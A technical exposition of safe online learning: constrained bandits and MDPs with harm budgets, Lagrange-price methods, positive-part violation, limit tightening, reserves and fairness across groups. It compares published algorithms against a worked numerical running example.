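*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) argues that net violation is the wrong measure when the learner must learn in the real setting without a simulator. A policy that alternates between unsafe and overly safe episodes can have zero net violation while breaking the limit half the time. The paper's example is a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next.

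Unlike net violation, positive-part violation also bounds the number of bad rounds. If it totals 375, at most 2,500 rounds can exceed the limit by 0.15 or more, and the front-loaded schedule has exactly that many.

### Prices that keep swinging

Cancellation can continue long after the start of a run. Suppose the learner knows the scores but changes its policy gradually, multiplying each arm's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{score}}$ in every round. While the price is below 2, the bold arm's weight grows relative to the cautious arm's, so it peaks just as the price passes 2. The price then keeps rising until the learner has shifted back to the cautious arm. By then the price is far too high, and the same overshoot happens in the other direction.

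When both updates use a step size of 0.1, the null arm is left out, and harms arrive exactly at their expected rate, the price swings between 0 and about 4. The bold arm's share ranges from about 97% to almost nothing, and each cycle takes roughly 1,250 rounds. Halving both step sizes doubles the length of a cycle but does not change the size of the price swing. In both cases, positive-part violation by policy grows by about 0.032 per round, or 320 over the whole run. Net violation never exceeds about 40 with the larger step size or 80 with the smaller one.

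Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which costly actions tended to earn more reward so that the limit would matter. They tried six parameter settings for each algorithm and reported the best, averaged over five runs. The standard price method kept exceeding the limit for as long as they ran it, although its average error shrank. A larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller.

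The paper's own method damps the swings by rewarding randomness in the policy and shrinking the Lagrange multiplier slightly in every round. A parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of both. In the simulations, the policy stabilized and positive-part violation grew more and more slowly, but the standard method had lower net violation.

Damping also introduces a bias. If the price shrinks by a fraction $\eta\tau$ in every round, it can hold steady at $\lambda$ only if expected cost exceeds the limit by $\tau\lambda$. At a price of 2, a $\tau$ of 0.01 means an excess of 0.02 per round, or 200 harms over the run. Müller and colleagues' theory sets $\tau$ to $T^{-1/7}$, which is 0.27 for 10,000 rounds. At that value, the learner in the running example would move toward choosing bold about 73% of the time, with an expected cost of 0.19, nearly twice the limit. Müller and colleagues report that their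 theoretical settings show a benefit only after many episodes, and they used settings found by trial in their plots.

Their guarantee is similarly weak for short runs. They proved that positive-part violation grows at most like $T^{0.93}$, the first such result for an efficient price method. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average excess per round falls to 0.1 only after more than $10^{14}$ rounds. The result does answer the question of Efroni and colleagues by showing that a price method need not keep breaking the limit indefinitely.

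The later *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) achieves a much better rate for positive-part violation, of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. Instead of adjusting the price gradually, it sets the price to zero when the optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and to a fixed high value otherwise. This removes the slow climb in the price at the start, but the cost estimate is still optimistic, so an untried arm can still look harmless for hundreds of rounds. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) continues the work on making the current policy converge, instead of only the average of past policies.

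### Objections to mixing the arms

Efroni, Müller and their colleagues object to letting a policy that is under the limit in one round make up for a policy that is over it in another. They accept the three-to-one mix because its expected cost is within the limit every time the learner uses it. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) goes further and penalises every play of an arm whose mean cost is above the limit, however much reward it brings.

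*Constrained learning in the bandit setting* (Chen, 2024) argues that, in a clinical trial, alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses does patients no good. The trial should look for a treatment that is both effective and safe enough for the person receiving it.

The benchmark is then the cautious arm's 4,000 instead of the best mix's 5,000. The algorithms of Chen and colleagues use optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, so they try the bold arm, but the number of times they play unsafe arms grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. With the confidence radius from the first section, a learner would need about 820 plays to rule out the bold arm, which would give a positive-part violation by arm of about 123. In a run ten times as long, that violation would rise to roughly 150, while the three-to-one mix's would rise from 375 to 3,750.

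### The reply when harms add up

If the damage is the sum of the harms, the front-loaded schedule and the steady mix do the same damage, and the positive-part violation of 375 reflects no extra harm. Counting it as a failure would lead the operator to drop the bold arm, giving up 1,000 units of reward to prevent 500 harms. An operator who wants that trade can lower the budget. This argument does not apply to the crashed vehicle or the patients in the trial, where later rounds cannot offset the harm.

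Even where harms add up, early overspending can reduce reward. The front-loaded schedule loses no reward, but the slow price start-up loses 600 and the optimistic price update loses 1,800, because both leave the learner with no budget at the end. An operator who cares only about the totals therefore still has reason to find and correct these two faults, for example by running the learner against a stricter limit.

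### What to log

For each round, the operator should record the probability of every arm, the arm played, the harm, the price and the learner's cost estimates. Logs often omit the probabilities, and without them nobody can compute the positive-part violation by policy afterwards. The calculation also requires the arms' true mean costs, which are usually best estimated from the whole run's data.

The most useful plot is cumulative harms minus the allowed line, $N_t - tB/T$. Elumar and colleagues plot the running average cost minus the limit, which is the same quantity divided by $t$. Dividing by $t$ can make a lasting excess look like a recovery. If the excess stays at 200 harms, the plotted value falls from 0.15 at round 1,333 to 0.025 at round 8,000.

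Experimenters should report the maximum of the cumulative plot as well as its final value, since the front-loaded schedule peaks at 375 but ends at zero. Some excess is due to chance. With the steady mix and no hard stop, the maximum exceeds 60 in about 5% of runs, so a peak of 200 or more almost certainly has another cause.

The table shows what each pattern looks like in the running example, with random variation smoothed out.

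| Pattern | Cumulative harms minus the allowed line | Harm rate in a moving window | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady mix | Stays near 0 | 0.10 | Near 2 |
| Bold first, then cautious | Climbs to 375 by round 2,500, then falls to 0 at the end | 0.25, then 0.05 | Below 2, then above 2 |
| Price starts at zero, step size 0.01 | Climbs to 200 by round 1,333, stays level until the hard stop near round 8,000, then falls to 0 | 0.25, then 0.10, then 0 | Climbs steadily to 2, then stays level |
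| Optimistic estimates set the price, step size 0.01 | Climbs to 600 by the hard stop near round 4,000, then falls to 0 | 0.25, then 0 | Zero for 900 rounds, then a slow climb to about 1.5 |
| Swinging price, step size 0.1 | Rises and falls between 0 and 40 | Swings between about 0.05 and 0.24 | Swings between 0 and 4 |

After a hard stop, the cumulative plot falls by 0.10 per round because the learner is playing the null arm. This looks like good behaviour unless the plot marks the stop. In some designs the price also stops changing then. In *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023), for example, the learner plays the null arm and skips the price update whenever less than one unit of budget remains.

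The length of the moving window matters. A window of 100 rounds is long enough to distinguish the bold arm's 25 expected harms from the 10 allowed, but a window of 1,250 rounds would cover a whole cycle of the swinging price and show a steady rate of 0.10. Cumulative violation can also hide the swings. Müller and colleagues found that the standard method's positive-part violation seemed to level off, and only the plot of individual episodes showed that it would keep growing.

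A quick check is to divide the Lagrange multiplier by the step size and compare the result with the excess harms since the multiplier was last zero. The two should match if the update uses the harms that occur. With the optimistic update, the excess at the hard stop is 600 harms, but the multiplier divided by the step size is only about 150. The learner has underestimated its harms by the difference, about 450.

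## Tightening the limit and holding slack in reserve

A learner whose penalty starts at zero goes about 200 harms over its allowance before the penalty takes effect. An operator who expects this can set the penalty's target below the real limit, which is called tightening. In the running example, the operator would set the target at 800 harms and keep the hard stop at 1,000.

### What a stricter target changes

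Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount of tightening per round, so that the price rises when costs exceed $B/T - \varepsilon$. If the price stays above zero and no hard stop intervenes, the earlier relation between price and excess becomes

$$\text{total harms} = B - \varepsilon T + \frac{\text{final price}}{\eta}.$$

With a final price of 2 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, the last term is 200. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 cancels it.

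At the resulting target of 0.08, each bold round adds 0.0017 to the price on average, so the price reaches 2 around round 1,176. By then the learner has caused 294 harms, 176 more than the real limit allows. It then plays the bold arm in 15% of rounds instead of 25%, and the excess shrinks by 0.02 per round until it reaches zero at round 10,000. The total is 1,000 harms. The reward is 5,000, the full benchmark, because the extra reward from the start-up offsets the lower reward over the rest of the run.

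The table shows other amounts of tightening, for a learner that knows the arms' scores and with random variation smoothed out.

| Tightening | Largest excess over the allowed line | Total harms | Play ends | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | Round 8,000 | 4,400 |
| 0.01 | 188 | 1,000 | Round 8,900 | 4,670 |
| 0.02 | 176 | 1,000 | Round 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.03 | 167 | 900 | Round 10,000 | 4,800 |
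| 0.04 | 158 | 800 | Round 10,000 | 4,600 |

The second column hardly changes. Tightening the limit corrects the total and recovers the lost reward, but people who arrive in the first thousand rounds still get the bold arm every time.

If the operator can guess the right price, starting there works better. The excess is the difference between the final and starting prices, divided by the step size. A starting price of 1.5 leaves an excess of 50 harms, and a starting price of 2 leaves almost none at any point in the run. A starting price of 3 leaves 100 harms unused and reduces reward by 200.

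### Why tightening needs slack

A stricter target only works if some policy can meet it. Suppose a service has to answer everyone, so the null arm is unavailable, and its safest arm has a harm rate of 0.09, which leaves a slack of 0.01 under the limit of 0.10. If the target is 0.08, every available arm exceeds it, so the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising for as long as the run lasts. The learner ends up playing only the safest arm, which reduces an earlier excess over the limit by just 0.01 per round.

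Liu and colleagues show that tightening the limit by $\varepsilon$ lowers the best available reward by at most $\varepsilon/s$ per round, where the slack $s$ is the margin by which some policy stays within the limit. If that policy replaces the best policy under the original limit for a fraction $\varepsilon/s$ of play, the resulting mixture meets the tighter limit. Since rewards are at most 1, the mixture loses at most $\varepsilon/s$ per round.

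For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $s = 0.10$, the bound on the loss is 0.20 per round. The actual loss is 0.04, because the learner can shift from bold to cautious instead of skipping rounds. The bound is still useful as a warning, since it grows quickly when the slack is small.

### A tightening that fades

Liu and colleagues make the tightening strong at first and let it fade. Their pessimistic-optimistic algorithm is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about the limit. For a single limit, it keeps a running total

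$$Q_{t+1} = \max\left\{0,\ Q_t + c_t - \frac{B}{T} + \varepsilon_t\right\}$$

and uses $Q_t/V_t$ as the price, with

$$\varepsilon_t = \sqrt{\frac{6}{t}}, \qquad V_t = s\sqrt{\frac{2t}{3}}.$$

The total $Q$ behaves like a queue. Each round's cost and tightening add to it, and the round's allowance reduces it. The cumulative excess is at most $Q$ minus all the tightening so far.

The proof compares how fast the expected queue and the total tightening grow. When $Q$ is large, the penalty outweighs any reward, and the slack guarantees that some policy shrinks the queue. This keeps the expected queue below a constant plus about $3.3\sqrt{t}$, while the tightening adds up to about $4.9\sqrt{t}$. After enough rounds the total tightening is larger than the expected queue, so the expected excess is zero or less from then on. The number of rounds this takes does not depend on $T$. Regret is of order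 $(1/s + d)\sqrt{t}$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe the rewards, or 3 for three unrelated arms.

The constants are far too large for the running example. With a slack of 0.10, the proven bound on the excess reaches zero only after about 26 million rounds, and one term of the regret bound is already 60,000. The bound on the excess also applies to expected cost. For the harms that actually occur, the bound on the probability of exceeding the limit shrinks like $e^{-s\sqrt{t}/50}$, which is still 0.82 at round 10,000, before accounting for a hidden constant.

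The main version also lets the learner see what every arm would cost in the current round before it chooses, which a bandit learner cannot do. An extension estimates costs from past rounds, assuming that they depend linearly on known features. Its expected excess reaches zero after on the order of $d^2\log^2 T/s^4$ rounds, or about 7.6 million in the example, ignoring constants.

The printed settings would be much too cautious for 10,000 rounds. The tightening exceeds the whole slack until round 600. A learner given the arms' scores would play the null arm for about the first 1,700 rounds, then only the cautious arm until about round 4,700. It would finish with about 530 harms and a reward of about 3,500, less than it would get by playing the cautious arm every round.

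Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm in two other settings. In the first, which had four arms, it had much lower regret than an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues, and both methods stayed within the limit. The limit was easy to meet, because it was 0.5 and the arm with the highest reward had a mean cost of 0.2. In the second, the algorithm assigned hospital patients to six wards, subject to limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources. In a representative run of 10,000 patients, the violations fell to zero within 54 rounds.

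The hospital test used $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ and $V_t = 4\sqrt{t}$. For three limits on each of six wards, the formula would have given a tightening about 21 times as large. But the hospital settings would be too loose for the running example, where the learner would use up its budget near round 5,500.

The tightening $\varepsilon_t$ has to match $V_t$. Once the price has settled, the excess is about the price times $V_t$, minus the total tightening. At a price of 2, $V_t = 4\sqrt{t}$ therefore calls for $\varepsilon_t = 4/\sqrt{t}$. With these settings, the learner plays the bold arm for only about 40 rounds before the price reaches 2, and its excess stays near 6 harms. This limits the excess during the run as well as at the end, but it requires knowing the right price in advance, just as starting the price at 2 does.

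### Staying under the line at every round

None of these methods guarantees a prefix budget, but a simple check does. The learner skips any round in which one more harm would exceed the budget. The question is how much reward it loses by skipping.

Suppose a learner knows the best mix and plays it with this check. On average, the mix uses as much allowance as each round adds, so the unused allowance drifts up and down at random. It repeatedly runs out, and each time the check forces some null rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner plays about 240 null rounds and ends with about 24 unused harms, for a loss of about 120 in reward.

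Keeping a small reserve avoids most of this. In *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (Kumar and Kleinberg, 2022), the learner compares its unused allowance with a threshold. Below the threshold it plays the cautious arm, which saves allowance, and above it the bold arm, which uses allowance. It skips only if the allowance falls below one unit. The threshold is proportional to the logarithm of the rounds remaining, so the learner uses up the reserve as the run ends. A threshold that stayed high would leave allowance unused, and one near zero would cause constant skipping.

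Kumar and Kleinberg prove that the regret of a learner that knows the arms' averages stays below a constant, however long the run. A learner that has to estimate the averages can achieve regret of order $\log T$. Under their formula for the threshold, the reserve would be about 22,000 harms at the start of the running example, so an operator would have to choose a smaller one. A reserve of ten harms would make skips rare after the opening rounds, and the loss would be about 10 instead of 120.

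### SUAK

SUAK, short for Strategic Under-utilization for Anytime Knapsacks, also keeps a reserve, but it learns the arms' averages as it goes and does not need to know T. Elumar and colleagues designed it for prefix budgets. In each round it works down this list and acts on the first item that applies:

1. If one more harm could push the average cost of its testing rounds above the limit, it skips.
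2. If one more harm could break the prefix budget, it skips.
3. If the data do not yet show whether some arm's harm rate is above or below the limit, it plays that arm as a test.
4. Otherwise, it solves the linear program with optimistic estimates and plays an arm from the solution.

When the solution mixes two arms, SUAK subtracts a reserve of $\log t/\omega^2$ from the unused allowance and uses the result to set the probability of playing the arm with the higher harm rate. Here $\omega$ is roughly half the smallest distance between any arm's harm rate and the limit. The reserve grows slowly, so the average harm moves closer to the limit over the run.

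Regret is of order $K\log T$, as in the best results for a total budget. No algorithm can improve on this growth in general, though Elumar and colleagues show this only with examples in which the limit does not bind. The constant in the upper bound grows with the inverse cube of the smallest distance between an arm's harm rate and the limit. If an arm's harm rate equals the limit, the guarantee fails, because testing can't show which side of the limit it is on.

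In the main simulation, eight arms had mean costs from 0.25 to 0.85, and the limit was 0.5 per round. Elumar and colleagues ran each algorithm for 2.5 million rounds and averaged 10 trials. The strongest competitor was Li and colleagues' method for total budgets, combined with a check that skips any round that might break the limit. SUAK skipped far less often but overtook this baseline only after about 1.4 million rounds.

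The delay comes mostly from testing, because two of the arms had costs within 0.1 of the limit, and SUAK's rule needs roughly 100,000 plays of each to determine whether its cost is above or below the limit. In a smaller simulation with three arms, none with a cost within 0.2 of the limit, SUAK had lower regret than the baseline over 500,000 rounds.

The running example is much harder, because the cautious arm is only 0.05 from the limit. SUAK would need about 380,000 plays to tell which side of the limit that arm is on, so a run of 10,000 rounds would end during testing. If SUAK tested the cautious arm first, it would earn about 4,000. If it tested the bold arm first, it would have to skip about 60% of rounds and earn about 3,200. For a run this short, a total-budget learner with a skip check and a small hand-picked reserve is the better choice.

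### Budgets that refill

A prefix budget is equivalent to an account that starts empty and receives 0.10 harms of allowance every round. Kumar and Kleinberg's model is more general because arms can also add to the budget. Bernasconi and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who each day either opens the shop or travels to the supplier for more stock.

In the price-based algorithm, the refill adds to the slack. If the null arm restored 0.05 units per round on top of a budget rate of 0.10, the slack would be 0.15, and the highest price the learner needs would fall from 10 to 6.7. If the operator does not know the refill rate, the algorithm leaves the price uncapped and uses an arm-picking procedure that adapts to the price's changing scale. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ whether or not the refill rate is known.

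A learner can also build up an allowance before it explores. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* suggests an opening phase that saves enough to cover later overspending. In the running example, 2,000 null rounds would save the 200 harms that the price start-up needs. The total would be 1,000 harms, and the learner would stay at or below the allowed line apart from random variation. But the reward would be 4,400, the same as with an early hard stop, because the run would still contain 2,000 null rounds.

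Saving with the cautious arm takes 4,000 rounds and loses no reward, since that arm belongs in the best mix anyway, but the operator needs to know in advance that the arm's harm rate is below 0.10. Only this repair moves the risky period to later in the run, which helps if the operator needs time to set up monitoring.

### When the slack is unknown

With one budget and a null arm, the slack is B/T. The slack becomes uncertain when the learner cannot skip rounds, or when it faces other limits that skipping does not help it meet.

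The operator can estimate the slack first. *No-Regret is not enough!* describes an earlier method that sets aside about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds for this, or 100 in the example. After 100 plays of the cautious arm, the estimated harm rate would typically be within about 0.044 of the true 0.05. The estimated slack could then be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.10, so a run of this length needs more than 100 rounds to estimate it.

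The alternative is an algorithm that does not use the slack, but then nothing caps the penalty for breaking the limit, and an arm-picking procedure with low regret over the whole run may not respond to the penalty in time. *No-Regret is not enough!* illustrates this with a run in three equal parts. One arm earns 1 per round in the first part, and another does so in the second. In the third part, both earn nothing and break the limit every time, while a safe arm is available throughout. A learner that switched arms at the right moment is T/3 ahead of any fixed arm after two parts. With that lead, it can incur heavy penalties in the third part and break the limit for T/3 rounds without its regret ever becoming positive.

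The remedy is to require low regret over every stretch of rounds, so that early gains cannot offset later mistakes. If both the arm-picking procedure and the price update have this property, the prices add up to at most $13m/s$, where $m$ is the number of limits, even though the algorithm never uses $s$. The excess is then of order $\sqrt{T}$ when the slack and the numbers of arms and limits are fixed. In the running example, the step size in the proof is less than one millionth, so the price would barely rise above zero before the budget ran out. An operator would have to choose a larger step size and test it.

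*Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) combines budgets with other limits, such as a minimum return on investment. Skipping a round uses no budget but does not improve the return on investment, so the null arm has no slack for that limit. The paper's algorithm uses a hard stop to stay within the budgets and exceeds the other limits by at most order $\sqrt{T}$. It receives each round's rewards and costs before choosing, so the result does not apply directly to bandits.

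When there are several limits, raising prices may not stop a violation. Suppose two limits each have a price of 20. A safe action earns 1 and stays 0.1 below both limits, for a score of 5. Another action also earns 1 but exceeds the first limit by 0.2 and stays 1 below the second, for a score of 17. The learner picks the second action and keeps breaking the first limit until the second price has fallen and the first has risen far enough. The proof shows that this cannot go on indefinitely.

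### When there is no slack

Without slack, the learner can never make up for an early excess. Suppose it cannot skip rounds and the cautious arm's harm rate is exactly 0.10. Each play of the bold arm adds 0.15 to the expected excess, so the roughly 820 plays it takes to rule out that arm leave a permanent expected excess of about 123 harms. Even if the learner plays only the cautious arm, about half of all runs finish above 1,000 harms.

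A learner that can skip rounds can stay within the limit, but it earns less reward. Kumar and Kleinberg show that when an arm uses budget exactly as fast as it comes in, even the best algorithm can have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. In the example, a cautious arm with a harm rate of 0.10 would trigger the skip check in about 240 rounds, which would reduce the reward by 96.

Learning is still possible if the operator accepts some violation of the limits. Elumar and colleagues report that a later method from the group behind *No-Regret is not enough!* uses confidence bounds to achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ without slack, but it can exceed the limits by an amount of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

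### Choosing the amount

For a learner with a price and a total budget, an operator can choose the tightening as follows.

1. **Check the price update.** It should use the harms that occur. If it uses optimistic estimates instead, the formula for total harms no longer holds, and the tightening will be too small.
2. **Find the slack.** Subtract the harm rate of the safest available policy from B/T, using a cautious estimate if the rate is uncertain.
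3. **Predict the final excess.** Simulate the learner without a hard stop, using rewards and harm rates from earlier data, and divide the price at the end by the step size. The peak price matters for the path but not for the total.
4. **Divide by T.** In the running example, 200 divided by 10,000 gives 0.02.
5. **Compare the result with the slack.** Half the slack is a sensible ceiling, and it is also the point at which the bound on the queue in Liu and colleagues starts to apply. If the result is higher, reduce the excess itself with a larger step size or a better starting price.
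6. **Simulate again with the hard stop on.** Vary the harm rates, since the right price depends on them.

There is little reason to add a large safety margin when a hard stop protects the total. In the running example, each harm left unused reduces the reward by 2. Each harm by which the tightening falls short ends the run about ten rounds early, which reduces the reward by about 3. The best amount of tightening is therefore slightly above the middle of the predicted range.

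An operator who can change the target during the run doesn't need an accurate prediction. Once the price has settled, the operator can set the target to the remaining budget divided by the remaining rounds. Without any tightening, the learner in the example has 667 harms left for the 8,667 rounds after the start-up, so the target becomes 0.077. The price should continue from its current value, because resetting it to zero would cause a second start-up.

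The tightening is too small if the excess is not falling fast enough to reach zero by the end. In the example, the right setting reduces the excess by about 60 harms over 3,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 15. A fall of only 20 would be a sign that the hard stop will come early. Shorter windows are too noisy to show whether the excess is falling fast enough.

The tightening is too large if the run ends with many allowed harms unused while the price is well above zero. If the price is zero, unused harms are not a problem, because the learner would not have gained reward by using them. A price that keeps climbing long after the start-up suggests that the target is lower than the available arms can achieve. In that case, more tightening makes the price climb faster without making the learner any safer.

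## Budgets when each round concerns a different person or case

In the running example so far, the learner has no information about the person each round concerns, so it treats all rounds alike. In practice, it often observes some features before it chooses, such as a patient's age and test results. These features let the learner earn more reward under the same total budget, because it can use the risky arm where it helps most. The extra harm then falls on the people in those rounds.

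### A benchmark that averages over people

Researchers call this problem contextual bandits with knapsacks. In each round the learner observes features $x$, picks an arm, and then sees that arm's reward and cost. A policy is now a rule $\pi(a \mid x)$ that gives a distribution over arms for every possible $x$. The benchmark is the best such rule:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,c(x,a)\Big] \le \frac{B}{T}.$$

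The limit applies to the average over everyone who might arrive. It doesn't restrict the expected cost for any particular $x$.

In *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, Agrawal and Devanur (2015) apply the averaging argument from the case without features to each $x$ separately, and show that no adaptive policy within the budget can earn more on average than this benchmark.

The benchmark still applies a single penalty $\lambda$ per harm. It gives each person the arm with the highest $\mu(x,a) - \lambda c(x,a)$ and mixes arms only when they tie. Because the penalty is the same for everyone, the budget goes wherever a harm yields the most reward.

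### Two groups under one budget

Suppose half the people in the running example belong to group A and half to group B. The bold arm has a mean reward of 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and everything else is the same for both. Switching a person from cautious to bold adds 0.20 expected harms in either group. It adds 0.4 to the expected reward in group A, or 2 per expected harm, and 0.2 in group B, or 1 per expected harm.

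If everyone gets the cautious arm, 500 of the 1,000 allowed harms are left unused. The best pooled policy allocates all 500 to group A, which allows 2,500 bold rounds in that group.

| Rule | Bold share, A and B | Harm rate, A and B | Reward per round, A and B | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled budget | 50% and 0% | 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.500 |
| Limit of 0.10 in each group | 25% and 25% | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.475 |

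Over 10,000 rounds, the pooled policy causes 750 harms in group A and 250 in group B. With separate limits, there are 500 harms in each group, and the total reward falls from 5,000 to 4,750. The loss is 250 because the separate limits shift 250 harms from group A, where each harm adds 2 units of reward, to group B, where each adds 1.

A learner that could not see the groups would also earn 0.475 by giving everyone the bold arm a quarter of the time. So in this example, the whole gain from seeing the groups comes from shifting harm onto group A.

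More detailed features concentrate the harm further. Suppose the gain from bold over cautious is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 across people, and the features reveal it exactly. The pooled optimum gives bold to the quarter of people who gain most and cautious to the rest. The reward rises to 0.53, but that quarter now faces a harm rate of 0.25, two and a half times the budget rate.

### When the shift is acceptable

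The answer depends first on who receives the reward. If the reward is advertising revenue for the operator, group A suffers three times as many harms as group B and gets nothing in return. If it is a health benefit to the patient, the people who face the extra risk also gain from it.

In the medical case, suppose a patient considers one harm as bad as losing $h$ units of reward. Switching to bold is worthwhile for a patient in group A if $h$ is below 2, and for one in group B if $h$ is below 1. Three cases follow:

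- If $h$ is between 1 and 2, the pooled policy moves both groups in the direction they would choose. Equal limits would expose group B to a treatment that isn't worth its risk.
- If $h$ is below 1, both groups want the bold arm, and the pooled policy denies it to group B because group A benefits more.
- If $h$ is above 2, neither group should get the bold arm, and the budget is too large.

Equal harm rates are therefore not always the fairer choice. But the medical argument for pooling requires that rewards measure what matters to patients. If the bold arm looks worse in group B only because clinicians record that group's recoveries less completely, the learner will withhold a good treatment, and more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake.

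An operator can also compromise by letting each group's harm rate differ from the overall rate by at most $\kappa$. The best total reward in this example is then $4{,}750 + 5{,}000\kappa$, up to the pooled optimum at $\kappa = 0.05$. With $\kappa = 0.02$, the harm rates are 0.12 and 0.08 and the reward is 4,850.

### Learning from people who are never quite the same

If every person has a different set of features, the learner cannot keep a separate average for each, so it needs a model that applies what it learns from one person to the next. Agrawal and Devanur describe each arm $a$ in round $t$ by a vector $x_t(a)$ of $m$ features, and assume that mean reward and mean cost are both weighted sums of these features with unknown weights. In the two-group example, four features would be enough, one for each combination of group and active arm.

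The learner estimates the weights by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights. It also computes a confidence set, an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that past features have covered well and wide in the others, so estimates are more precise for patients who resemble earlier ones than for unusual patients.

Each round has four steps:

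1. Observe the features of every arm.
2. For each arm, find the highest reward and the lowest priced cost that the confidence sets allow.
3. Play the arm with the highest value of optimistic reward minus $Z\theta_t$ times optimistic cost.
4. Raise $\theta_t$ if the observed cost was above B/T and lower it if the cost was below. Stop once the budget is used up.

The price is $Z\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and $Z$ caps the price. The cap must be at least OPT/B, the average reward per unit of budget, and at most a constant multiple of (OPT/B + 1). A cap of OPT/B is high enough because the best policy uses its budget on the most rewarding uses first, so allowing one more harm never adds more reward than the average harm does. In the example, OPT/B is 5 and the right price is 2.

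OPT is unknown, so the learner spends the first $T_0$ rounds estimating it. In each of these rounds it plays the arm whose features lie in the most uncertain direction, regardless of reward. It then computes the best policy for the people it has seen, with a slightly relaxed budget, and scales the result up to the full run.

This estimate is the source of the method's main restriction. Its error is of order $mT/\sqrt{T_0}$, which must be smaller than the budget, but a longer opening phase uses up more budget. Agrawal and Devanur set $T_0 = \sqrt{T}$ and therefore need B to exceed $mT^{3/4}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is then at most of order

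$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{B}+1\right) m\sqrt{T\,\ln(dT/\delta)\,\ln T},$$

where $d$ is the number of limited resources.

For 10,000 rounds and four features, the minimum budget is 4,000 harms, more than the 2,500 the learner would cause by playing the bold arm every round. At a budget rate of 0.10, the run would need more than 2.5 million rounds to meet the condition.

The regret bound does not depend on the number of arms, which helps when there are thousands of products or advertisements. Earlier methods compare the learner with a fixed list of policies and need a subroutine that finds the best policy on past data. Agrawal and Devanur prove that this search is NP-hard for linear policies, so an efficient method probably does not exist.

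### Plugging in a regression method

Rewards and harms are often not weighted sums of features. *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2023) lets the operator use any regression method with a suitable error guarantee. It extends the Lagrange game, in which one procedure picks arms and another sets weights on the constraints. The arm-picking procedure builds on SquareCB, an algorithm by Foster and Rakhlin.

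SquareCB converts predictions into probabilities. The arm with the best predicted score gets the highest probability, and every other arm gets

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\nu + 2\gamma \times \text{gap}(a)},$$

where the gap is the distance to the best score, $\gamma$ controls how much the learner explores, and $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a price of 2, the scores in group B are 0.3 for cautious, 0.1 for bold and 0 for null. With $\gamma = 50$, the learner plays cautious 92% of the time, bold 5% and null 3%. An arm that looks only slightly worse gets tested often, and a clearly bad one gets tested rarely.

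Slivkins and colleagues also allow "at least" constraints, which set a minimum for some total. An operator who worries that group B will never get a useful treatment could require at least 500 bold rounds in that group. In the two-group example, this requirement moves 100 harms from group A to group B and lowers the best reward from 5,000 to 4,900.

A hard stop cannot enforce an "at least" limit, because the total starts below the minimum and stopping would keep it there. The algorithm therefore runs until round T, and Slivkins and colleagues measure its performance by the larger of its regret and its largest constraint violation. Their bound on this quantity is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the budgets grow in proportion to T and some policy satisfies all the constraints with a constant margin. Without those conditions, the bound is of order $T^{3/4}$. When all the limits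 are "at most" limits and there is a null arm, they also obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with a hard stop.

### Limits on groups need very small budgets

A limit on the difference between groups is also a budget. Each harm in group A counts as +0.5 and each harm in group B as −0.5, and the total must stay within a small range around zero, which keeps group A's share of the harm close to half. With a tolerance of 0.01 on each group's harm rate, the range is 50 in either direction.

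A limit of 50 is close to the smallest useful budget, because chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 16 even if the learner treats both groups identically. A method that needs budgets of $T^{3/4}$, or 1,000 here even without the factor $m$, cannot enforce that limit. A limit of 1,000 would correspond to a tolerance of 0.20, while even the pooled optimum differs from the overall rate by only 0.05.

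*Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues, 2023) reduces the minimum budget to about $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. It also allows negative costs and does not need a null arm.

They explain the old barrier using the relation that overspending is about the final price divided by the step size. A designer who doesn't know the right price has to allow for one as high as 1 divided by the budget rate, B/T. With the usual step size of $1/\sqrt{T}$, the safety margin is then $\sqrt{T}$ divided by B/T. In the running example this is 100/0.10 = 1,000 harms, the entire budget.

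Chzhen and colleagues let the learner find a suitable step size during the run. The step size starts at $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the learner tracks how far total cost exceeds a slightly tightened limit. If the excess passes a threshold, the learner doubles the step size and restarts with a price of zero. A large enough step size keeps the excess below the threshold, so there are few restarts, and the margin by which the limit is tightened need not depend on the unknown price. With high probability the learner stays within all its limits, and regret is of order $(1+\lambda^*)\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\lambda^*$ measures the size of the right prices under the tightened limits. They acknowledge that their constants are much larger than necessary. In the running example, the printed constants give a margin of more than 30 harms per round, against a limit of 0.10.

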